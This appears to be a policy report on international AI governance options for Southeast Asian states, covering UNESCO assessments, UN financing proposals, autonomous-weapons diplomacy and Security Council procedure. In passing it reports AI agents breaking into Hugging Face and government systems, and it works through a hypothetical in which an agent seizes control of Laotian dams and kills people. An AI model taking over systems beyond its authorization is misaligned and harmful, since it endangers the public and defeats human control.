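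The members' claim that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks" is less convincing. A narrow tool that identifies rice diseases is safer than a general chatbot, but using one does not stop somebody else's AI agent from breaking into the agriculture ministry's systems.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and its readiness assessment

In November 2021, all of UNESCO's then 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the main UN text on AI ethics. It starts from human rights and dignity, sets out ten principles, and gives advice on applying them in areas such as health, education, data and the environment. It also says that states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

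The Recommendation is soft law, so governments face no penalty for ignoring it, but officials can cite it. The Nation Thailand (2026) reported that Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, called the Recommendation an important foundation for safeguards that are practical, enforceable and verifiable.

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology helps a government find out how far it is from being able to apply the Recommendation. The process usually goes like this:

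1. **Agreement.** The government chooses a lead ministry and agrees with UNESCO on a national team. If the lead ministry has no influence over the health or interior ministries, its report will probably have none either.
2. **Questionnaire.** A local expert or research institute collects statistics, laws and policies.
3. **Consultation.** Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss the answers and add what the documents leave out.
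4. **Report.** The team describes the country's strengths and gaps and makes recommendations.
5. **Follow-up.** The government decides which recommendations to carry out, who will do it and with what money.

The questionnaire covers five areas.

| Area | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Does the country have a data protection law, and does anyone enforce it? |
| Social and cultural | Which groups and languages do AI systems leave out? |
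| Scientific and educational | Do universities teach AI and its ethics? |
| Economic | How many companies and workers use or build AI? |
| Technical and infrastructural | How good are the internet, electricity and data centres? |

The result is a profile of the country rather than an overall grade. Governments are more willing to take part because they can't be ranked last, but journalists and opposition politicians find it harder to show that a country has made no progress.

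Indonesia completed its assessment in 2024. It already had a national AI strategy from 2020, a data protection law from 2022 and a ministerial circular on AI ethics from 2023, but no AI law. Internet access was much better on Java than on the eastern islands, and Indonesians speak more than 700 languages. The recommendations mainly called for clearer rules, a national body to coordinate AI policy, and training, though the Indonesian report may word them differently.

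In August 2025 Indonesia's digital ministry published a draft roadmap for consultation and later prepared the two draft presidential regulations on the roadmap and on AI ethics. These steps match the recommendations, but they are weak evidence that the assessment worked, because the government had been moving in this direction since 2020 and might have written the same drafts without UNESCO. The evidence would be stronger if the drafts cited the assessment's findings, or if the government had funded something it had previously refused to fund.

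The methodology is a good way to discover that three ministries each thought another was responsible for AI. It is not a safety test, and a country could complete the whole questionnaire without anyone putting a question to a chatbot. A government worried about AI safety could add three questions of its own:

- Who can order a ministry to switch off an AI system tonight?
- Who could test a system in the national language next month?
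- Whom would a foreign developer call if its agent had opened government files?

If the answer to any of these questions is "nobody", the government has found a gap it can start to close without waiting for the rest of the report.

The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. It has been paying about 8% of the organisation's budget, so governments that want an assessment in 2027 should ask early who will pay for it.

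### What the ITU and UNDP do

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is made up of governments, but companies and universities also help develop its technical standards. These standards are voluntary unless a country adopts them into law. The ITU has run the AI for Good summit since 2017. IISD reported that a new AI for Good Global Commission met for the first time at the July 2026 summit and called for urgent action on trust and equal access.

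The ITU's AI Skills Coalition is more useful than the summit for officials who need training. It offers courses from about 50 partners, including UN agencies, universities and companies. Most of the courses are open to the general public, so they are better as an introduction to AI than as preparation for testing it.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) works mostly through its offices in developing countries. This is a great advantage because its staff can help a ministry long after a visiting expert has left. UNDP also runs two studies of its own, an AI Landscape Assessment and an AI Readiness Assessment.

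A small digital ministry could go through UNESCO's assessment, UNDP's assessment and the scoring in ASEAN's roadmap in the same two years, with the same two officials answering similar questions each time. To avoid this duplication, it should give each organisation the answers it gave the previous one and ask for help with the gaps instead.

### Resolution 78/311 and the small states' playbook

The General Assembly's main text on the subject is resolution 78/311, which it adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. China sponsored it, and more than 140 states co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages richer countries to help developing ones through training, technical assistance and the sharing of technology. It also favours an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which fits China's objections to American controls on chip exports.

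The resolution does not commit any government to a specific amount of funding, a deadline or a number of trained officials. A smaller state can still cite it when requesting help. However, a general request for "capacity-building" may result in a discount on cloud computing, so a ministry that wants people to test AI systems should ask for them specifically.

Singapore and Rwanda launched the AI Playbook for Small States in September 2024 through the digital arm of the Forum of Small States, a UN grouping of 108 countries. The playbook collects members' experience with finding talent and resources, governing AI and dealing with its effects on society, so that governments can borrow what has worked in places of similar size. This makes sense for countries without the resources for many failed experiments.

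A Timorese official would probably learn more from Rwanda than from Singapore, because Rwanda has had to build its institutions on a low income. The playbook was also written before AI agents were widely used, so it doesn't cover incidents like the one at Australia's Medicare portal.

### The Secretary-General's proposals for money

The Global Digital Compact of 2024 asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres to propose voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building. In July 2025, he proposed a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. According to the United Nations, the fund would focus on countries with little or no AI capacity and could help some of them reach a basic level within two to four years.

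That basic level has six parts: skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international collaboration. Most of the countries that need it are among the 92 that the UN counts as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided its money equally among the 92, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. That would be a large sum for Laos's digital ministry, but not enough to pay for a substantial data centre.

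Guterres's report contains several ideas for raising the money.

One proposal is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion at the higher rate would require $6 trillion of transactions. The report compares the idea to the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But the governments that adopted that charge made it compulsory, whereas a company could stop donating after one bad quarter.

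With bonds, donor governments would promise payments over many years and investors would provide the cash at once. Vaccine programmes have used this model successfully with pledges of 10 to 20 years. It suits training and institutions better than computing equipment, because donors could still be paying for chips ten years after they were discarded.

Under one form of debt relief, creditors would cancel a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity. This could help a heavily indebted country, though its government may reasonably prefer to spend the savings on schools.

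The report also warns that existing funding promises are unreliable. A summit in early 2025 announced a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, but some announcements of this kind did not identify the source of the money. Even if that fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might get nothing from the plans announced so far.

In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems. He said this was "less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single tech company", as Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) reported. That is true of the few companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, but none of them is obliged to contribute.

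When he introduced the Panel's first report on 1 July 2026, Guterres said in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that he would "soon" set out proposals to help countries build capacity, but he did not mention a sum. It is unconfirmed whether he published a separate plan. In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something he had called for, and at the Barbados summit in November he again spoke of it as a proposal.

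It is also unconfirmed whether any government, foundation or company has pledged money to the fund. In the UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9* lists only one milestone, the submission of the financing report, and marks it as completed.

This is a bad time to raise money for a new AI fund. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes record unpaid contributions to the UN and a sharp fall in development aid. The fund would need money from governments that are already cutting aid for food and medicine.

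### The Barbados summit and the network of centres

At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for talks on a global framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply them. He wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

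The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, to give each country access to a basic amount of computing power. ASEAN could benefit from such a pool, since Laos and Timor-Leste would each leave any machines of their own idle much of the time. The members would first have to agree where to put it and who could see the data on it.

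A UN-supported network for AI capacity-building already has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Earlier in the year, 14 countries had nominated institutions, and Vietnam was the only ASEAN member among them, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Vietnam's centre could be a good partner for Laos or Cambodia. The number of centres is a poor measure of their work. A better one would be how many officials from other countries they have trained to do a specific job.

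Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A small state can put such a clause in a contract without help from the UN. The switch would protect a hospital from a chatbot that had started to give dangerous advice, but it would not stop an agent attacking a Barbadian bank from outside, because the bank would not be the agent's customer.

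### Whether capacity-building makes anyone safer

Supporters of capacity-building argue that a government cannot regulate what it doesn't understand. An official who has adapted a language model knows how easily it can invent facts, and will ask a supplier better questions. The same skills help governments adopt AI and check it. Gill also told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only from frontier models. Better-trained officials can help reduce those risks.

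The opposing argument is that capacity-building mainly speeds up adoption, which creates new risks. A health ministry with 20 AI tools and no one to test them is less safe than one with no AI tools. Companies have a clear interest in faster adoption. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it also needed to spread faster, especially in developing countries.

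No public breakdown shows how much of the money for AI capacity goes to testing, incident response or oversight, but the financing report suggests that the share is small. The report lists six parts of basic capacity, and none is testing or incident response, although skilled staff could do both. Of its four examples of useful non-financial help, only one, a German training programme for policymakers, is about oversight. The main evidence given for the programme's success is that over 87% of graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months", which can be a good start but doesn't show that anyone is safer.

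Testing is not neglected because it is expensive. Suppose Laos set up a small office with the following budget. The costs are rough assumptions.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Five staff, one of them responsible for incidents | $200,000 |
| Rented computing power and access to models | $100,000 |
| Native speakers to write and mark test questions | $60,000 |
| A yearly exercise with hospitals and banks | $40,000 |
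| **Total** | **$400,000** |

The office would cost $1.6 million over four years. That is about 15% of the $11 million Laos would get from an equal share of a $1 billion fund, and 5% of its share of a $3 billion fund. A translator who could prepare 30 test questions a day would finish the first 600 in 20 working days. The joint test that Singapore led used about that many per language.

Keeping the staff would be harder. If two of the five left for companies in Singapore or Bangkok, the office would lose 40% of its skilled staff in a month. The Emirates Foundation and its partners point out, in a paper reported by Khaleej Times, that institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years. Laos should therefore pay the salaries from its own budget if it can, and use donor money for equipment, translation and training.

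Donors could also use payment terms to tie adoption to safety. The financing report favours grants that release money only when a country reaches agreed milestones. One milestone could be publishing a test of a chatbot in the national language before a ministry puts it into general use. Another could be naming the official who can switch it off. These conditions would cost little, but donors should also pay for the test, or the poorest countries will lose the grant.

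Even a well-funded office in Vientiane would be as weak as ASEAN AI SAFE on the most severe risks. But it could respond faster when something went wrong and stop Lao ministries from buying systems that fail in the Lao language. Donors and ministers should therefore ask training programmes how many systems their graduates have tested, and how many they have rejected or switched off. A programme that can report only course attendance has probably done more to promote AI adoption than to improve safety.

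## Handling military AI and threats to international security

The General Assembly barred the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue from addressing military AI, and ASEAN's guides do not cover purely military systems. Other bodies deal with these systems, and governments mostly send different diplomats to them than to the civilian AI talks. An official who wants to raise concerns about an AI weapon, or about an AI incident that could start a conflict, must first work out which of these bodies to approach.

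### Why military AI has separate tracks

Weapons had their own treaties and UN committee long before AI became a concern, so the diplomats who already dealt with mines and missiles took on AI weapons too. Armed forces also keep their systems secret, and states with large militaries would probably have refused to discuss them at a Global Dialogue attended by companies and charities. Leaving military AI out therefore made the civilian bodies easier to create.

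| Subject | Where states discuss it | What can come out |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | An expert group in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | A protocol that binds the states that ratify it |
| Other military AI, including in nuclear command | The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament | Recommendations |
| AI in Southeast Asian armed forces | ASEAN's defence ministers | Joint statements |
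| AI incidents that threaten international peace | The Security Council | Binding decisions, unless a permanent member vetoes them |
| Civilian AI | The Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and other Assembly committees | Reports, summaries and recommendations |

This division works badly when the cause of an incident is unclear. If an AI agent shuts down the cranes in a port, the cause could be a fault, a crime or an attack by a foreign army, and the government may need days to find out which. The Scientific Panel can study the fault and the crime but not the attack, and no similar UN panel assesses the evidence on military AI. The UN announced a new initiative on military uses of AI in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The initiative might fill this gap if it includes independent experts.

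Civilian AI can be harder to agree on than military AI. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which covers economics and development, approved a draft on governing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the United States and the European Union had objected. Less than a month earlier, 163 states had voted for a text on autonomous weapons in the First Committee.

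### What an autonomous weapon is

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). This definition excludes drones whose pilots aim and fire by remote control and arguably includes ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, though navies had such guns decades before modern AI.

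The law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Supporters of a special treaty argue that commanders can't reliably fulfil any of these duties with a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons. The ship's gun would probably remain legal, but a drone that searched for soldiers and killed them by itself would not.

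States that oppose a treaty usually argue that existing law is enough and that accurate machines may spare civilians. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software setting can determine whether the same drone waits for a human's approval or attacks without it. This is a serious problem for inspectors but a weaker objection to the ban itself, since the law already forbids many acts in war that outsiders can prove only afterwards.

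### The expert group in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and later set up a group of governmental experts. They decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States alone can block a decision.

The group's last task was to prepare "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the main contents of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. On 5 September 2026 it agreed on a text that defines the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that by then 76 states, 70 of them parties to the Convention, supported negotiating a binding treaty.

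Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand have long followed the Convention's talks as observers. Observers can speak, but they cannot block a decision or count towards a majority of the parties. A smaller state that cares about the result should therefore consider joining the Convention.

### The General Assembly's votes

Because no single state can block a text in the General Assembly, supporters of a treaty have also put forward a resolution there every year since 2023.

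| Date | Yes–no–abstain | What the text does | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 (78/241) | 152–4–11 | Asks the Secretary-General to report on states' views | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2 December 2024 (79/62) | 166–3–15 | Sets up talks in New York, open to all states | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 1 December 2025 (80/57) | 164–6–7 | Asks the Convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
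| 29 October 2026 (First Committee) | 163–5–9 | Calls for negotiations | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

After the committee's vote in 2026, the text still needed a vote in the full Assembly, which is normally held in December. The result of that vote is unconfirmed.

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two texts. China abstained each time. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described China's ambiguity as calculated, because China supports a binding agreement only "when conditions have matured". Ukraine voted yes in 2023 but abstained in 2024, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. These governments may have feared that a ban would restrain them but not Russia. Of the six, only Poland abstained in 2025.

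No ASEAN member has voted against any of the four texts.

| ASEAN members | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent | Not against |
| Timor-Leste | Did not vote | Yes | Yes or absent | Not against |

The 2023 and 2024 votes come from the official records of the UN General Assembly's two resolutions titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names every state that opposed the text or abstained, and none is in ASEAN. For October 2026, press reports name all five states that voted against but only some of the nine that abstained.

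Myanmar's votes in 2023 and 2024 do not show what the army would accept, because they came from the ambassador of the civilian government it overthrew in 2021, who had kept his seat at the UN.

A yes vote also requires little of a state. The Philippines went further by hosting a regional conference on autonomous weapons in Manila in December 2023. But none of the seven countries that proposed opening treaty negotiations at the Convention's review conference was from ASEAN.

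### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted "negotiations", which would have committed the parties to bargain over an agreement. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

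The result, a two-year process that leaves the legal form of the outcome open, falls between the positions that states and campaigners brought to Geneva. In early October the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a one-year treaty process. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

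Guterres had asked for much more. In October 2023 he called on states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations. Some press reports describe 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations, but states missed that target too. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in his last appeal he asked the conference only to "move towards" negotiating.

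Nakamitsu is right that the agreement is progress, since the parties had never before agreed to draft an instrument. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding protocol if the experts recommend one in 2028. A full draft by the end of 2027, with the bans written into its articles, would be a better sign of progress because states could take it to another forum.

### Getting around the consensus rule

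Supporters of a treaty have three options if the consensus rule defeats them in Geneva.

They could use Article 8 of the Convention. A party proposes a protocol, the Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views, and a conference follows if a majority agrees. A majority of the 128 parties is 65 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), and 70 already say they want negotiations. Every state could attend, including Indonesia and other non-parties. The conference would still need decision-making rules, and the treaty's opponents would certainly try to make it work by consensus.

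They could negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both efforts began after talks under this Convention had disappointed supporters of a ban. They could also ask the General Assembly to call a conference that decides by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The main objection to all three is that Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out, and a treaty without the leading producers might restrain only states that have no such weapons. The mine ban suggests that this is too pessimistic, since the United States never joined it but largely stopped using and exporting anti-personnel mines for many years. That precedent is now weaker. In 2025 the Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided to leave the mine ban because they feared Russia. Autonomous drones are also cheaper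 and more useful to a small army than mines.

A treaty would still be worth having for most ASEAN members. They are more likely to face these weapons than to lead in making them, and the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could also get them. A binding rule would at least give a government a reason to refuse a supplier and to ask its neighbours to do the same.

### Military AI that leaves the decision to a person

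Armies also use AI to recommend targets, analyse images and plan supplies. If a person approves each strike, the system is not an autonomous weapon, and the Geneva group does not cover it. But an officer with only seconds to check a machine's choice of target may approve it without proper scrutiny, a problem that ASEAN's guide warns about among company reviewers.

The Assembly deals with these systems in a separate set of resolutions. The Netherlands and South Korea led the work on the first, resolution 79/239 of December 2024. The second passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and set up informal exchanges between states in Geneva. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. No ASEAN member opposed it or abstained. Informal exchanges produce no negotiated text, so this track is several years behind the one on autonomous weapons.

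On the same day the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, demanding that humans keep control over these systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. False or corrupted data could lead to a mistaken launch decision, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution. The three Western governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably objected less to the principle than to the Assembly demanding it.

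### The ASEAN defence ministers' statement

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted their first joint statement on AI in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. Defence ministers meet separately from the digital ministers who wrote ASEAN's guides, and belong to its political-security pillar. The ASEAN (2025) text welcomes the digital ministers' work, notes that members' armed forces already use AI, and commits the ministers to four things:

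- promoting responsible use of AI, and ensuring that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines"
- improving the technology of members' armed forces and narrowing the gaps between them, through training, joint research and technology transfer
- cooperating on AI through existing bodies, such as the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network
- encouraging the expert groups that ASEAN's militaries run with eight partners, including the United States, China and Russia, to take up AI

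Of the ministers' promises, only the one on responsibility would limit how an army uses AI, and it does not require human control. If a drone chose its own target and hit a school, the army could keep the promise by saying that the officer who launched it was responsible, even though no human had controlled the strike. The phrase "human judgement and control over the use of force" appears only in the preamble, which recognises the need for safeguards but does not commit anyone to a particular one.

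The preamble to the ministers' statement names the dangers of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, which a negotiator can quote. The statement does not mention autonomous weapons, a treaty or any forbidden use, and it has no procedure for testing military AI or for warning a neighbour when a system malfunctions. The ministers wrote more about acquiring AI than about limiting it, partly because their armed forces differ so much. An analysis by RSIS, a school of international affairs in Singapore, lists those differences and vulnerability to cyberattacks among ASEAN's continuing problems.

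Five months after the Penang meeting, Thailand and Cambodia fought on their border. In a crisis like that, one side could easily mistake a malfunctioning drone for a deliberate attack. The defence ministers already have direct communication links for emergencies. They could agree to call each other within an hour when an AI-guided system crosses a border or fires by mistake. Such an agreement would require no new body or definition of an autonomous weapon, and even governments that distrust each other would have a reason to use it.

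### The Security Council's meetings on AI

The Security Council, the only UN body that can give orders to every state, has held at least four main meetings on AI.

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the next meeting in December 2024. South Korea, then an elected member, held a debate on AI during its presidency in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots recorded UN Secretary-General António Guterres saying at the debate that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm".

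France chaired the meeting of 23 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, a European diplomat said its main purpose was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI losing control in ways that affect security. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that July. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the Council the dangers were "real and imminent".

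Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. OpenAI had said beforehand that he would ask for common benchmarks to measure what AI can do and how well companies' safeguards work. Amodei made more specific requests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026):

- a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
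- common standards for testing models, and better ways to verify the results
- international reporting of serious safety incidents

A smaller state could quote the last request whenever a developer or another government calls incident reporting impractical. The requests are useful evidence that a leading developer thinks it could comply. But a government should not simply adopt the companies' versions, because those companies would have to follow the rules and would like to help write them.

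The permanent members disagreed about what to do. France wanted an international framework, and China called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and said governments should build their own expertise and share best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

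The meeting led to no decision, and whether any elected member proposed one is unconfirmed. The Council often holds briefings without planning to adopt anything, so this was not a failed vote. But the American position would discourage anyone from drafting a resolution that created a regulator or gave orders to developers. No ASEAN member had a seat in 2026, so the region's governments could not have sponsored a resolution.

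A narrower resolution might have a chance of passing. By the end of 2027, the Council's committee on Resolution 1540 is due to review how states have kept weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. An elected member could propose adding that states should prevent terrorists from using AI systems to help make these weapons. The United States could accept this more easily than a new regulator, because each government would decide how to do it.

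### Asking the Council to act on an AI incident

Suppose an AI agent from an American developer takes over the controls of several dams in Laos. It cuts the electricity they export to Thailand and releases water that kills people downstream. The agent is still active, and the developer has not answered Laos's calls. Laos has no seat on the Council, but it could proceed as follows.

1. **The request.** Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any member bring the Council a situation that might endanger peace. Laos writes to the Council's president and asks for an urgent meeting. The letter should stress the deaths, the harm to a second country and the risk that someone will blame a foreign army. If it reads like a complaint about a faulty product, members will say the case belongs in a court. Thailand's signature would help a great deal.
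2. **The agenda.** If a member objects to the meeting, the Council votes on whether to hold it. This is a procedural decision, so nine votes are enough and no veto applies. In January 2022 Russia tried to stop a meeting about its troops near Ukraine and lost by ten votes to two. Once the meeting starts, Laos can ask to speak but can't vote.
3. **The draft.** Laos can write a resolution, but only a Council member can have it put to a vote, so Laos needs a sponsor. Its draft might order all states to make developers preserve their records, help stop the agent and report back in 14 days. A statement by the Council's president would be quicker to write but needs the agreement of all fifteen members.
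4. **The vote.** The resolution needs nine votes and no veto. The United States could well veto an order that was obviously about an American company, and China might do the same for a Chinese one. The Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain in some votes on peaceful settlement, but that rule does not cover binding measures, and Washington would deny being a party anyway.
5. **The Assembly.** Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto to debate it. States can also call an emergency session within 24 hours under a procedure from 1950 known as "Uniting for Peace". This takes nine votes in the Council, again without a veto, or a majority of UN members. The Assembly can then make recommendations by a two-thirds majority.

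The UN General Assembly can embarrass a government but not force it to act. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 states voted in the Assembly to demand a withdrawal, but Russia did not withdraw its forces.

Laos would also have trouble proving its case. The records of what the agent did belong to the developer, and Laos would need the resolution to obtain them but couldn't get it passed without that evidence. It could start with a draft that only asks states to have the records preserved and shared with the affected governments. The United States might abstain, since voting against it would suggest that its company had something to hide.

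Even a quick Security Council meeting would take a day or more to arrange, while the agent could open another dam in minutes. Laos should first disconnect the dam controls and keep calling the developer and the American embassy. It should send its letter to the Council at the same time, because the prospect of a public meeting in New York gives the US government a strong reason to make the developer answer before the meeting begins.

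## Working with the United States, China and Japan

In the Security Council, ASEAN's members mostly have to wait for the United States and China to agree. In their own region, they have something to bargain with, because the United States, China and Japan all want Southeast Asian partners in AI.

| | Main offer | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Investment in supply chains, and access to leading chips and models | Minerals and components, barriers against China, light regulation |
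| China | A seat in a new AI organisation, shared technology, open models | Support for the organisation and influence over technical standards |
| Japan | Language models, testing methods, training | Rules compatible with its own, and customers for its companies |

### American offers, from 2024 to Manila

In October 2024 ASEAN's leaders and the United States, then under President Joe Biden, issued a joint statement in Vientiane on promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The same phrase appears in the title of the American-led resolution 78/265. The statement is soft law and is useful today mainly as a precedent. For example, a Thai negotiator who wants to discuss testing can point out that an American president has already accepted safety as a subject for cooperation with ASEAN.

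President Donald Trump told Southeast Asian leaders in Manila on 17 November 2026 that the United States led the world in "superintelligence" and urged them to concentrate on rare earths and magnets, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Pitches US Leadership In AI And Energy To Southeast Asian Leaders*. HeadTopics quoted him as saying that America was leading "by a lot" and would keep it that way. HeadTopics' *Trump Reaffirms US Commitment to ASEAN Allies at Manila Summit* (2026) reported that he added "We have to be careful with it like everything else", but he proposed nothing specific.

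The formal results of Trump's meeting with ASEAN dealt with online scams. *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN* (See, 2026) describes these as a relatively low-priority subject. The Quad, a group of the United States, Australia, India and Japan, met the same day and dealt more with AI. Trump said the group would spend over US$85 million on access to "trusted AI ecosystems" across the Indo-Pacific. No ASEAN member belongs to the Quad, so Southeast Asian governments may receive some of this money but will have no vote on how the group spends it.

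### Pax Silica and its Philippine site

The largest American offer is Pax Silica, a programme to build AI supply chains among friendly states, from minerals to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories, including Singapore, and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. The Philippines joined in April. Singapore and the Philippines are the only ASEAN states among the members that The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named in June.

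Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the Pax Silica Declaration non-binding, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes it as two pages with no enforcement mechanism. Its stated purpose is to "reduce coercive dependencies", and Asia Society points out that the text heavily implies the coercion comes from China.

The programme's public funding is also modest. The State Department has launched a $250 million Pax Silica Fund to attract private investors, but the fund still needed Congress's approval when NIICE's *Pax Silica* described it. Trump's party has since lost heavily in the midterm elections, so a government counting on this money should consider what happens if Congress refuses.

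A second text, the AI Opportunity Statement, could matter more for AI safety. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed it in June 2026, committing themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In return, signatories can expect wider access to computing power and to jointly exported packages of AI technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). An ASEAN government that signed would find it harder to defend a law like Vietnam's, because American companies would quote the statement against it. The State Department has published the list of signatories, so officials can check which neighbours have signed before proposing regional rules.

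The programme's flagship project in Southeast Asia is a planned 1,620-hectare site in Capas, in the Philippine province of Tarlac. It would process minerals and make components for AI and semiconductors, but not house data centres. In June, *US-Philippines AI hub could draw $10bn, with a 99-year lease* (Constantin, 2026) reported an official estimate of $10 billion in investment and a possible 99-year lease to the United States. *Philippines says Pax Silica deal not to be signed at ASEAN Summit* (HeadTopics, 2026) reported that Philippine officials expect the agreement to preserve the country's sovereignty over the site and deny diplomatic immunity to foreign staff.

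Philippine officials disagree about how far the talks have got. According to The Philippine Star's *Philippines, US may sign Pax Silica AI hub framework within 2026* (2026), a trade undersecretary told reporters on 10 November that "there are no substantive issues" and that he hoped to sign within the year. Ten days later President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that nobody had discussed specific provisions, though the agency responsible for the land had sent him a legal framework in October. He may have meant that nothing was final. Even so, farmers and Indigenous Aeta families who fear losing their land cannot know what their government has offered.

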